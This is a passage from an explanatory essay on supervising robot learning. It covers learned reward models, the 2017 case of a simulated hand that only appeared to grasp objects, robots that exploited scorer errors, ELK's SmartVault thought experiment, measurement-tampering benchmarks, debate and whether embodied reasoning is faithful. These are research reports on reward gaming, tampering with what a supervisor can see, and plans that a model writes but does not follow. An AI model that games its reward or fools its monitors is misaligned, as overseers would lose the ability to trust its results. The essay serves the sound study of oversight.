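| Source of reward | Monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 2 | 9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 10 | 16 |
| Human scorer | 15 | 18 |

The order matches the two models' accuracy as scorers. In simulation, too, more accurate reward models produced better robots, with a correlation of 0.83. The two models' average errors differ by only about a quarter of a grade, but the arm learned to move the monkey half the time with the more accurate model and barely learned at all with the other.

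The human scorer only had to see whether the monkey was on the towel, so human judgement was reliable and could serve as a standard for the models. The experiment didn't test cases where people can't tell whether the task succeeded either.

A November 2026 survey of newer scorers by Liang, Lin and colleagues, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, reviewed 114 methods and tested 27 scorers on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best scorers ranked complete attempts well enough to pick out the good ones. Their running scores during an attempt were less reliable, because those scores tracked how far along the attempt was more closely than whether the task was getting done.

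This probably comes from the training data. In a successful demonstration, a frame halfway through usually shows a half-finished task, so many developers use elapsed time as a ready-made label for progress. A scorer trained this way may keep raising its score after a robot has put an object on a shelf and knocked it off again. A version of Robo-Dopamine with 3 billion weights, built to detect such reversals, still missed more than half of the falls. RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress.

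This would be a serious weakness in scoring grips, because a run that goes well until the glass starts to slip near the end looks in most respects like a success. Also, none of the 27 scorers indicated when the camera view needed to judge the outcome was missing.

### Training against a learned scorer

Liang and colleagues describe an experiment, CriticHack, in which researchers trained a robot controller against a fixed learned reward. Its success rate rose, but it also handled the wrong object more often, which the success rate alone would not have shown. Liang and colleagues also cite work on a real robot in which learned reward models gave too much credit to unsafe behaviour and to movements that only superficially resembled the task, while human evaluators rejected both.

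Using the scorer to choose among movements is less demanding than using it for training, because the scorer only needs to rank the robot's proposed movements correctly. The robot's own network doesn't change. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compares the two uses with a critic, a network that estimates how well an action will turn out. When the critic only chose among proposals, robots improved on new objects that resembled the ones in training. Changing the robot's own network could help more on similar objects, but on less similar ones it generalised poorly and sometimes made the robot forget what it could already do.

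Selection can't give a robot a good grip if the robot never proposes one, and the more proposals the scorer rates, the more likely it is to greatly overrate one. A poorly matched scorer can also make the robot perform worse. In one simulated test that Liang and colleagues cite, such a scorer cut a robot's success rate to less than a fifth on instructions chosen to be difficult.

### From labels to movement

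A model that mislabels 0.1 per cent of photographs will, on average, get fewer than one in 832 wrong. A robot that makes mistakes at the same rate while folding a box, which takes 832 control steps, can do far worse. If it never recovers from its first mistake, because its training data covered none of the situations that follow, it will be off course for an average of about 268 of the 832 steps. A student that is slightly more accurate than its supervisor on single actions might therefore do much better or much worse over a whole task, depending on how well it recovers.

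Copying a demonstrator is especially prone to this problem, because good demonstrations rarely show how to recover. DART, a remedy that Brown and colleagues mention, deliberately disturbs the demonstrator's movements so that the recordings cover more situations, but it still needs a demonstrator who knows what to do in those situations. Where there is no such demonstrator, a reward model can help, because it can score the robot in any situation and let the robot work out how to recover. The scores are useful only if the reward model generalises to situations that nobody has judged.

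A robot's actions also determine what data it learns from. AlexNet labelled the same photographs whatever the student did. As a robot improves, it moves away from the situations its supervisor has judged and towards those where the reward model predicts the most reward, including any whose reward the model overestimates. Christiano and colleagues saw this effect when they collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. The comparisons in this test came from the true reward rather than people, so human error was not the cause. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains.

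New comparisons help only with faults that the person comparing can see. If that person cannot tell a secure grip from a lucky one, more comparisons will repeat the same mistakes on the very grips that the reward model already overrates.

Success is also harder to measure. No published study appears to have measured performance gap recovered (PGR) on a physical robot, or to have directly tested weak-to-strong supervision on walking robots or on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

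PGR is hard to calculate here partly because the formula needs a score for the weak supervisor. Experimenters can score a weak controller that demonstrates a task by counting its successes, but a model that only scores videos never performs the task and so has no success rate. The RoboReward results allow a rough substitute, which is the share of the improvement from human scoring that each model achieved. RoboReward 8B achieved 64 per cent on the toy monkey task and 88 per cent on the drawer task, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 achieved 7 and 44 per cent. These figures are measured from the robot's performance before training rather than from the supervisor's performance, so they are not comparable with the PGRs for photographs or chess.

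The strong ceiling is also a problem because it requires correct labels. Experimenters could use a robot trained with reliable success signals as the ceiling, but only for tasks where such signals exist, and those tasks need weak-to-strong supervision least.

Physical trials are slow, and running only a few makes the performance gap recovered (PGR) unstable. Suppose a weak controller succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts, the student in 13 and the ceiling robot in 15. The student has closed 3 of the 5 successes between the weak controller and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. Two more successes by the student would have made it 1, and two fewer would have made it 0.2.

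## Cases in which the supervisor was misled by what it could see

Counting successes measures a robot's skill only if the person counting can recognise a success. In 2017, people training a simulated robot hand to grasp objects could not always tell whether it had succeeded. OpenAI reports that the hand moved between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it.

### The hand in front of the camera

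A single camera records the direction of a point but not its distance. If a point is $Z$ metres in front of the lens and $X$ metres to one side, its horizontal position in the picture is

$$x = f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

where $f$ is a constant that depends on the lens. An object 2 metres away and 20 centimetres to the side therefore appears in the same place as a hand 1 metre away and 10 centimetres to the side. The hand will look twice as large as it would next to the object, but a rater comparing short clips can easily miss that.

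The agent began with random movements. When the hand happened to stop in front of the object, the raters saw what looked like a grasp and would have preferred that clip. The reward model then learned to score such positions highly, and reinforcement learning made them more frequent. The agent did not need to know that anyone was watching. A rule against false statements would have made no difference, because the process involved no language and the clips accurately showed what was in front of the camera.

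OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The repair was simple once the researchers had noticed what was wrong. The case shows that training on human preferences can produce the appearance of a motor skill without the skill. It doesn't show how common this is, because OpenAI published an animation of the failure but no figures on how often it happened.

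### Robots trained on a model's scores

Similar failures have occurred with AI scorers. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, mostly in simulation. The robots started with random movements, and their only reward was a model's running estimate of their progress. With GPT-5 as the scorer, the robots succeeded at least half the time on seven tasks, and with Gemini 3 Pro on five. On many of the other tasks, the scorer gave high progress estimates while the true success rate stayed near zero.

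Some of the scorers' mistakes closely resembled those of the human raters in 2017. When something blocked the view of an object, the models sometimes classified it as lifted, and they wrongly classified a gripper near an object as holding it. The robots learned to put the camera or the objects into positions that produced these errors.

Schroeder and colleagues also trained their own scorer, SOLE-R1. With it, robots reached 50 per cent success on 24 tasks. The researchers reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause. False detections of success accounted for 42 per cent of the failures with GPT-5 and 9 per cent with SOLE-R1. SOLE-R1 more often missed real progress, such as a brief contact, which slows learning without rewarding false successes. Its training data included many unsuccessful attempts. A version trained only on expert attempts, some with sections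 played backwards, was much easier to exploit.

A scorer can also go wrong when nothing blocks its view. *Robometer* (2026) reports that RoboReward, the scorer from the toy monkey experiment, often gave a real robot arm full marks for picking up the wrong object. This ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The arm's success rate rose from 20 to 55 per cent with RoboReward, but reached 85 per cent with the paper's own scorer, also called Robometer.

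Robometer had the same weakness. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They then tested the trained controllers on a real arm. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the arm succeeded and the percentage in which it failed by opening the upper drawer instead. "True outcome" is a reward the simulator computed from the drawer's position.

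| Source of reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| RoboReward | 23.1 | 25.7 | – | – |
| True outcome | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer, other objects reset | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Neither the rising success rate nor the scorer's overall accuracy showed that it had trouble telling a success from an attempt that opened the wrong drawer. Given one successful and one failed attempt, the scorer rated the success higher 85 per cent of the time. When the failed attempt had opened the wrong drawer, this fell to 54 per cent, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because most failures in the data were attempts that achieved very little, which the scorer recognised well.

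Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for reinforcement learning that penalises large departures from the original behaviour. If $p_0(\tau)$ is the probability of an attempt $\tau$ before training and $r(\tau)$ is its score, the best possible result of training makes the probability of that attempt proportional to

$$p_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. With a large $\beta$, any kind of attempt that scores above the average becomes more common. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Suppose for simplicity that every attempt gets the average score for its kind, which works out at about 0.18 for the remaining failures. With $\beta$ at 0.5, successes then rise from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23. Both grow at the expense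 of attempts that achieved little, even though the scorer ranks successes slightly higher.

Trainers can use the same reasoning to predict this problem before training. They run the untrained robot a few hundred times, label the attempts, and check whether the wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they would replace. The check was right in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues tried it, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In a cube-stacking task, for example, they predicted trouble in only one of three arrangements. The robot went from stacking the wrong cube 20 per cent of the time to 69 per cent in that arrangement, and stopped stacking the wrong cube in the other two.

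The check would not have caught the hand in front of the camera, because it relies on people to label the attempts correctly. People who saw only that camera's view would have labelled the illusions as successes.

The last row of the table shows a fix that requires a simulator but no labels. After each attempt, a program put every object that the instruction did not mention back in its starting position, produced new pictures and had Robometer score those. With this change, opening the upper drawer earned nothing.

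Unlike the 2017 case, these experiments give rates, but only for two tasks in which a plausible wrong object was close to the right one. A robot with one drawer and no other objects nearby could not choose the wrong one.

### The diamond and the two reporters

A much more capable system might make its cameras show something false in ways that people could not discover. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system controls its many locks, doors and other moving parts. A model predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, people judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system carries out the sequence with the best-looking video.

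Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief replace it with a convincing fake or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The videos look the same, so choosing a sequence by its video does not favor the ones that keep the diamond safe. As with the robot hand, the system acts on the physical world and makes no statements.

To predict the video correctly, the model must represent what will happen to the camera or the diamond. Such information, which a model holds but may not report, is called latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", a second output of the same model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

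Two different reporters would fit those answers. The "direct translator" translates the model's representation of the room into terms people use, so it gives the true answer. The "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from the video and the actions. In the simple situations people reach the true answer, so the two reporters give identical answers and have the same loss. They differ only when a plan is good enough to fool people, which is when the diamond's owner most needs the truth.

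Mistakes in the labels make training break the tie in favour of the human simulator, which is the wrong outcome. If people fail to notice a fake diamond, only the simulator reproduces their label.

Adding cameras would make deception harder, and Christiano and colleagues think having many independent sensors is sensible. They do not want to rely on this, partly because a sufficiently capable system might deceive all of them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews proposals from a contest on the problem, describes another strategy. Two worlds can look identical on camera even though the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so trainers could try to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening.

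Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method once they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They show that correct answers to easy questions do not guarantee an honest reporter. They do not estimate how often training would produce a human simulator instead, and they consider it unclear which one gradient descent would find.

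### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem in experiments with language models. Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements so that a result looks good when it is not. One of the paper's four datasets consists of short programs in which a "robber" may remove a diamond from a vault. Three measurements check for the diamond by its shine, its hardness and the vault's printed contents. In some programs, a hard rock has replaced the diamond, and altered code reports the expected shine and contents.

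The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to tell from its internal activations whether the diamond was really there. They had simple examples known to be free of tampering, but used no correct labels for the cases that might involve it. One method uses cases where the measurements disagree, since these may be failed attempts at tampering. It learns which activations accompany the disagreement and looks for them in cases where all the measurements look good.

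Methods of this kind did better than simple baselines on three of the four collections, but they were far from reliable. On a collection of stories about an AI system that may fake its profits, a classifier trained on correct labels separated real from faked success almost perfectly, so the model contained the information needed to tell them apart. The methods that did not use those labels recovered only part of it. On the fourth collection, about whether a program was correct or merely passed its tests, no method clearly beat the baselines.

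All the examples were text, and the researchers wrote or generated the tampering themselves. They did not train any system to avoid detection, which would have made the task harder. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a related approach to distinguishing a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that someone will make the camera show the diamond.

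For a robot hand, the measurements could be a front camera, a side camera and a touch sensor. If the hand only covers the object, the front camera will show a grasp but the other two will not, and this disagreement will reveal that the grasp is false. A reader of the blog post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* objects that for most important tasks, nobody can build several robust measurements of the same outcome. Grasping seems to be an easy case. It would be harder to find three independent measurements of whether a robot had cared well for a patient.

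### An opponent with a second camera

In a debate about the robot hand, one agent would claim that it had grasped the object. The opponent could reply that the fingers were a metre too close to the camera and ask for a side view. In a simulator, the experimenters can produce that view from the recorded positions, and neither agent can alter it. The view would settle the debate, so if the hand's reward depended on the verdict, it would no longer be rewarded for just covering the object.

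The judge might do as well without a debate if it always looked at both views. An opponent becomes more useful when there are too many views, moments and sensor readings for the judge to check, because the opponent has a reason to find the one that exposes the mistake. With a real robot, the second camera has to be running during the attempt and out of the robot's reach. Without such a camera, the opponent could ask the robot to lift the object, which will stay on the table if the hand isn't holding it.

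The opponent needs no extra evidence to show that the agent opened the wrong drawer, because it only has to point out which drawer is open. But a judge that recognises the action and not which drawer the instruction means might reject this correct objection. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one.

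Debate also fails if neither agent knows the relevant fact. For example, two agents that learned from the same camera may both be unable to tell how far away the hand is. An honest agent can also lose if it knows the fact but can't prove it. It may know from a touch sensor that the fingers are empty but have no way to prove that the reading is genuine.

Christiano and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which applies even if debate and amplification work as intended. They imagine AI assistants that use these methods to teach people as much as possible about the SmartVault. Training by gradient descent may still give a model some knowledge with far less compute than any assistant would need to explain it. For instance, a model that explains why a protein folds as it does could take much more compute to train than one that only predicts the shape. The SmartVault could then corrupt a computer's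 memory through some property of transistors that people do not understand, and no debate that was practical to run would reveal it. By contrast, anyone who saw a hand in front of a lens from the side would understand the problem at once.

### More labels from the same camera

Weak-to-strong supervision would train the student on labels from raters who see only one camera view, in the hope that it learns what a grasp is. But the raters also count it as a grasp when the hand only covers the object in that view. Because this error is predictable, the student can fit the labels better by learning what looks like a grasp from that camera than by learning what a real grasp is. More labels of the same kind would not change that.

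Reinforcement learning can make this worse. If illusions are rare at first, the labels hardly distinguish the two concepts, so a student could learn either. Once training rewards illusions, they become more common, as the wrong-drawer failures did. New labels from the same camera will then contain more of the mistakes that favour the wrong concept. Labels from a second angle would help because the illusion works from only one direction.

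The true concept may be more natural for the student than the one implied by the bad labels. A robot that has learned to predict what its touch sensors will register needs to represent whether its fingers are holding something, because that determines what happens when it lifts its arm. How the hand looks from one camera is relevant to much less. Such a student might treat the bad labels as noise. The 2017 result does not count against this, because the reward model there learned from the raters' comparisons and had no earlier knowledge of grasping.

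A model trained to predict camera images must represent the camera's view very well, so a reporter may learn to describe that view just as easily as it learns to translate what the model represents about the actual scene, although Christiano and colleagues also find translation plausible at first sight. In the stories about faked profits, Roger and colleagues found that some classifiers trained only on simple, correctly labelled examples did worse than chance at telling real success from faked. Those classifiers generalised from the easy cases in the most natural way and rated the fakes as more genuine than the real successes.

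## Robots that reason in words, and robots that do not

In many current robot systems, a language model plans the task in words, and a second, faster network turns camera images into movement. A supervisor can check the written plan, but this is useful only if the robot's movements depend on it.

### A planner and a controller

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind divides the work between a planner and a controller. The planner, a vision-language model called Gemini Robotics ER 2, takes the user's instruction, looks at the room, works out the steps and tracks progress until the task is done. The controller is a vision-language-action model. Together they can handle tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

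Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced a new controller in November 2026. According to Google DeepMind's product page of the same name, it can make a humanoid step, squat and bend without losing its balance. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, the planner followed the workflow while the controller moved a humanoid's arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the robot sorted loose metal brackets into containers with 96 per cent success. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, so the figure could mean 24 successes in 25 or 960 in 1,000. Anyone can see whether a bracket is in the right container, as with the bowling robot's pins.

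Google DeepMind also tests whether its models refuse dangerous requests disguised as ordinary ones. Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 2. Tests like this cover what a robot agrees to do but not how hard its fingers press while doing it.

A language model can also move a robot without a separate controller, by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised every task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only its notes and code from practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

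Every model completed every walking test, and GPT-6.2 Astra never failed to play a given melody on a toy piano, add on an abacus or fit a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none of them ended a test with any laundry in the washing machine. The same three models scored 79, 75 and 78 on an earlier set of tasks with a real robot arm, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

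Code is convenient to supervise. If a program closes the hand until the fingers have moved a fixed distance, a critic can point to that line and run the program on a narrower glass. The critic helped in a similar way in debates about programming problems, by supplying a failing test. A critic can't point to such a line in a vision-language-action model, because the robot's grip depends on millions or billions of weights.

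### Writing a plan before each movement

In embodied chain-of-thought, the controller itself writes a short text about the scene and its next step before moving. It then uses this text as part of the input for computing the movement.

DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion weights, reasons in words before it acts. When told to turn on a stove, it writes where the stove, its knob and the robot's arm are, and that it should turn the knob. It then outputs ten actions at once. Each action is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. After those ten actions, it looks again, writes new text and outputs the next ten.

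Such text can help people find out why a robot failed. In an example from *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), which introduced the method, a robot that should have picked up a screwdriver reached for a hammer, which its text had labelled as a screwdriver. People could also correct the text. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) recounts that rewriting it once per attempt to follow human feedback raised the success rate on the hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent. But the 2024 paper warns that a model could write one plan and carry out another.

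### Editing the text to see whether the robot moves differently

Trinh and colleagues tested that possibility by swapping object names in the user's instruction or in the robot's own text, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated table-top tasks, with 600 attempts in each of four conditions. In the most informative condition, the robot received a wrong instruction together with the text it would have written for the right one.

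The table shows how far success on the original task fell, in percentage points, compared with attempts in which nobody had changed anything.

| Instruction | Robot's text | Fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Objects swapped | 20.8 |
| Objects swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 85.8 |
| Objects swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 38.0 |

The wrong instruction had lowered success by 85.8 points, and the correct text restored 47.8 of them, or 56 per cent. The movements must therefore depend on the text, since nothing else in that condition named the right object. But they also depended on the instruction, because success was still 38 points lower than in the unaltered attempts. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points.

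The experimenters chose these tasks because all ten take place in the same scene, so the picture does not show which one the robot should do. In three other collections of tasks, where the picture shows more of the goal, corrupting the text did less damage. The experimenters also corrected the text more often than any person could while a robot was working, replacing it before every group of ten actions, up to 30 times per attempt.

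Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, got a less encouraging result from the same model. They trained a separate network to predict, while the robot was still writing, whether the finished text would be correct. When the text seemed likely to be wrong, the network steered the robot towards better words. The robot's statements about whether it was holding something went from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent correct, and its statements about what to do next went from 68.8 to 85.9 per cent. But across 1,509 simulated attempts, the task success rate hardly changed.

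In one case, the robot wrote that it had grasped a box of cream cheese while it was still reaching for the box. Correcting the sentence made almost no difference to the robot's next ten actions.

The two results are compatible if this robot uses words to choose an object and images to guide its hand. Trinh and colleagues changed the object named in the text, and the images could not show which object was intended. Karnik and colleagues mostly corrected statements about things the cameras could see, so the controller could ignore the text and still act correctly. Consistent with this, swapping objects did the most harm of the seven text corruptions that Trinh and colleagues compared.

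*Guide, Think, Act* (2026) reports what happened when each part of a robot model's three-part plan was removed. Removing the part that locates objects in the picture reduced performance the most, and removing the breakdown of the task also hurt a good deal. Removing the sketch of the robot's motion, the part closest to the motor skill, mattered least, apparently because the network could recover some of the intended motion by itself.

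Driving seems to be different. Karnik and colleagues also tested Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes a reason before choosing a path. In one scene, it wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green, although it was turning left and the arrow was yellow. When the researchers replaced this reason with one about the yellow arrow, the car slowed to a stop. Steering the model's text raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent. On the 300 simulated drives that had gone worst, collisions fell by 30.4 per cent.

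A driver's important decisions, such as whether to stop at an arrow, can be put in a sentence, which may be why correcting the sentence helped. However, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) had people evaluate a leading driving model and found that better reasoning did not consistently come with better paths. The paper separates functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. In a test of artificial rare situations, training for faithfulness made the model 1.6 times as responsive as a leading alternative.

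*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) found that robots trained on written reasoning could skip it at run time and act faster without losing the gain in performance. The training had presumably improved their internal representations. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) attributes the benefit to shaping the network's representations, and finds that longer or more explicit text is not enough. If a robot learns this way and then stops writing, its supervisor has no written reasoning to read.

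### What a debate about the plan can change

If one agent proposes that a robot pick up a wet glass at once and another proposes that it dry the glass first, they can debate the choice in words, because the judge knows that wet glass is slippery. The verdict will change what the robot does if the robot's movements follow its plan.

If the robot doesn't follow its written plans when it moves, training on the verdicts could teach it to write better plans without teaching it to move better. The supervisor might then trust the robot more without good reason. The trainers can test for this in advance by editing plans and watching whether the robot's movements change, as Trinh and colleagues did. They would have to repeat the test for each kind of statement, since a robot that follows the name of an object may ignore a sentence about how to grip it.

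Debating plans would also reduce the number of debates. With one text per ten actions, the 832 control steps of folding a box would need 84 debates instead of 832, and a planner that divides the job into a few large steps would need even fewer. However, the debates would leave the movements within each step of the plan to the controller.

Those movements include most of the motor skill. "Grip the glass firmly" could describe both a grip that holds and one that slips, and the difference appears in DeepThinkVLA's seven numbers, not in its text. Debate can deal with grip force only if somebody turns it into a claim the judge can check.

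For a simple grip, physics supplies one. If two fingers press on opposite vertical sides of a glass, each with force $N$, friction can support the glass as long as

$$2\mu N \ge W$$

where $W$ is the weight of the glass and $\mu$ measures how well the fingers grip its surface. A glass weighing 3 newtons needs 3 newtons of pressure from each finger if $\mu$ is 0.5, and 7.5 newtons if water has lowered it to 0.2. The debaters could disagree about $\mu$, and the experimenters could measure it by pulling on the glass.

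A judge can check balance in a similar way when a robot is standing still on level ground. The robot stays upright if its centre of mass is above the area its feet enclose, which the judge can check from the positions of its joints. A walking robot's centre of mass is often outside that area, and the robot relies on its next step to avoid falling. The judge would need a prediction of the next second or so, and the debaters could disagree about that too.

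In Artificial Analysis's pour-over coffee task, the robot has to get at least 150 millilitres of water through the filter and spill no more than 5 per cent. Two agents could predict those amounts and find out who was right. But the test measures only the pour as a whole. It doesn't show which turn of the wrist caused the spill, and it can't assess qualities that nobody has worked out how to measure.

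Even a verdict in words can come too late. With the steering method of Karnik and colleagues, DeepThinkVLA took about 4.4 seconds per group of actions, and a glass can slip out of a hand in far less time. Debate would therefore have to improve the controller during training or choose a cautious plan before the robot touches the glass.

### Choosing movements by predicting their results

A robot does not need words to plan. Some systems generate images of the future before they act, and others pass internal representations from a slow network to a fast one. A system can also predict the results of many possible actions and pick the one whose result is closest to a goal.

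Meta's V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known example. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video with parts of the picture hidden. An encoder turns video into a representation, a long list of numbers, and the network learned to predict the representation of the hidden parts from the visible ones. It did not have to predict pixels, so it could ignore unpredictable details such as the exact movement of leaves.

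Internet video does not show which motor command caused which movement, so the researchers froze the encoder and trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, which included the arm's movements. These recordings needed no rewards or task descriptions.

To use the system, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. If $z$ represents the present scene, $z_g$ represents the goal and $P(z,a)$ is the predicted representation after a sequence of actions $a$, the robot looks for

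$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \lVert P(z,a) - z_g \rVert_1$$

or in words, the actions whose predicted result differs least from the goal. The search tries many random candidates, keeps the best, tries new ones close to those and repeats. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and searches again.

The arm moved cups to a new place in 80 per cent of attempts and boxes in 65 per cent, in two laboratories whose robots had contributed no training data. It needed intermediate pictures to guide it, and the position of the camera affected how well it worked. Each action took about 16 seconds to plan, compared with about four minutes in the same experiment with Cosmos, a model that predicts video.

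### LeCun's case for fixed objectives

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, described the general design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* in 2022. He argues that text contains too little of what people and animals know about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old child has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models were trained on. He also argues that a model that produces one word after another tends to drift into error. If each word has an independent chance $e$ of making the answer wrong, and later words cannot correct it, an answer of $n$ words is right with probability $(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of 1 per cent, that is 37 per cent for 100 words.

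His proposed safeguard is to build the objectives into the search. A robot would choose actions by minimising a total cost such as

$$C(a) = C_{\text{task}}(a) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, G_i(a)$$

where $C_{\text{task}}$ measures how far the predicted result is from the goal, each $G_i$ is a guardrail and $\lambda_i$ is its weight. One guardrail might add a large cost to any predicted future in which the robot swings a knife near a person. The designers would fix these terms, and neither training nor a user's instructions could change them. A language model has only learned a tendency to refuse, and a cleverly worded request may get round it. The search, by contrast, would reject the knife swing however the user phrased the request.

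This is an advantage if the cost measures the right thing. But $G_i$ has to be computed from predicted representations, in which no number is labelled "a person is nearby". Somebody has to train a network to recognise that condition, and the network will make mistakes, which remain as long as the guardrail is kept fixed.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that LeCun's paper leaves the central problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to write built-in costs that would reliably give a capable agent the motives its designers want. LeCun's design also includes a trainable critic that predicts future costs, and the critic could generalise in ways the designers did not intend. LeCun expects engineers to improve the objectives step by step as they build and test more capable systems. That could work for faults that show up in testing, but it works less well for a fault that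 looks like success, as when the simulated hand in 2017 appeared to grasp an object it was not touching.

Searching over many possible actions makes a guardrail's rare errors more likely to matter. V-JEPA 2's planner compared 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. If a guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous action per 1,000 candidates, a search of that size will find an average of eight, and it will pick one if the predicted result also looks closer to the goal. Search can also favor actions whose results are predicted wrongly. For example, a robot may choose a grip because the prediction leaves out the water.

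The argument about drifting into error also applies to predicted futures, since small errors in one step can grow in the next. In both cases, the formula assumes that the system can't correct itself, but language models can often revise a wrong step, and V-JEPA 2 takes a new picture after every action.

Recent results also weaken the claim that systems trained mainly on language cannot act well in the physical world. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general-purpose language models now hold the first two places in the company's index of robot performance, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. On precision tasks, the leader's odds of success rose 21-fold in three months, after a year without measurable progress. But these models also train on images, and they have trouble with dishes and laundry, so LeCun may be right that something is missing.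 Predictive systems could matter for supervision even if they do not surpass language models, since a robot could use a language model to plan and a world model to move.

### Weak labels for a predictive system

Weak-to-strong supervision suits such a system fairly well. The weak supervisor's labels can train a readout, a small network that takes the frozen representation as input and outputs a judgement such as "secure grip". Burns and colleagues did much the same with photographs, using students pretrained without labels. The students outperformed AlexNet, the weak supervisor that had labelled the photographs for them.

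Readouts of this kind work on V-JEPA 2's representation when the labels are correct. With the encoder frozen, a readout was 77.3 per cent accurate at identifying which of 174 everyday hand movements a video showed. Some of these movements differ only in direction, such as pushing something from left to right or from right to left, so the readout must have used information about motion. The remaining step is to train one on labels from a less reliable supervisor, though the readout would still learn any errors it could predict.

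The search could then use the readout as a penalty or constraint, but it would tend to find grips that the readout misjudges, much as robots have learned to exploit their reward models. Trainers could limit the damage by searching less widely, or by trying some of the highest-scoring grips on glasses they are willing to break and adding the results to the labels.

### Debating predicted futures

Debate needs evidence the judge can understand, and predicted video might provide it. One agent could propose holding a glass from the side, and the other from below. Each would show a video of what it expects to happen over the next two seconds. Either could then choose a disturbance, such as a bump to the arm, and show how that would affect the other's grip. The judge could compare the videos without understanding how either agent chose its forces.

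This is only a proposal. The debate experiments with images used existing pictures, and the robot in the V-JEPA 2 experiments searched for its actions without an opponent.

One advantage of this idea over debating verbal explanations is that trainers can eventually check a prediction against what happens. If an agent predicts that the glass will stay within a millimetre of its place in the hand, a recording can show that it slipped five millimetres. Trainers could penalise agents for wrong predictions as well as for lost debates. They could also sometimes carry out the losing proposal, so that an agent would risk being caught if it falsely predicted that its opponent's grip would fail.

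Inaccurate predictions would cause problems whether or not the agents shared a world model. If they shared one that ignored water, both agents' predictions would show a secure grip, leaving them nothing to dispute. If each had its own, a dishonest agent could search thousands of possible futures for one that was convincing but false. The consultant in the pixel experiments chose its cells this way, even though it was choosing among real pixels rather than predictions.

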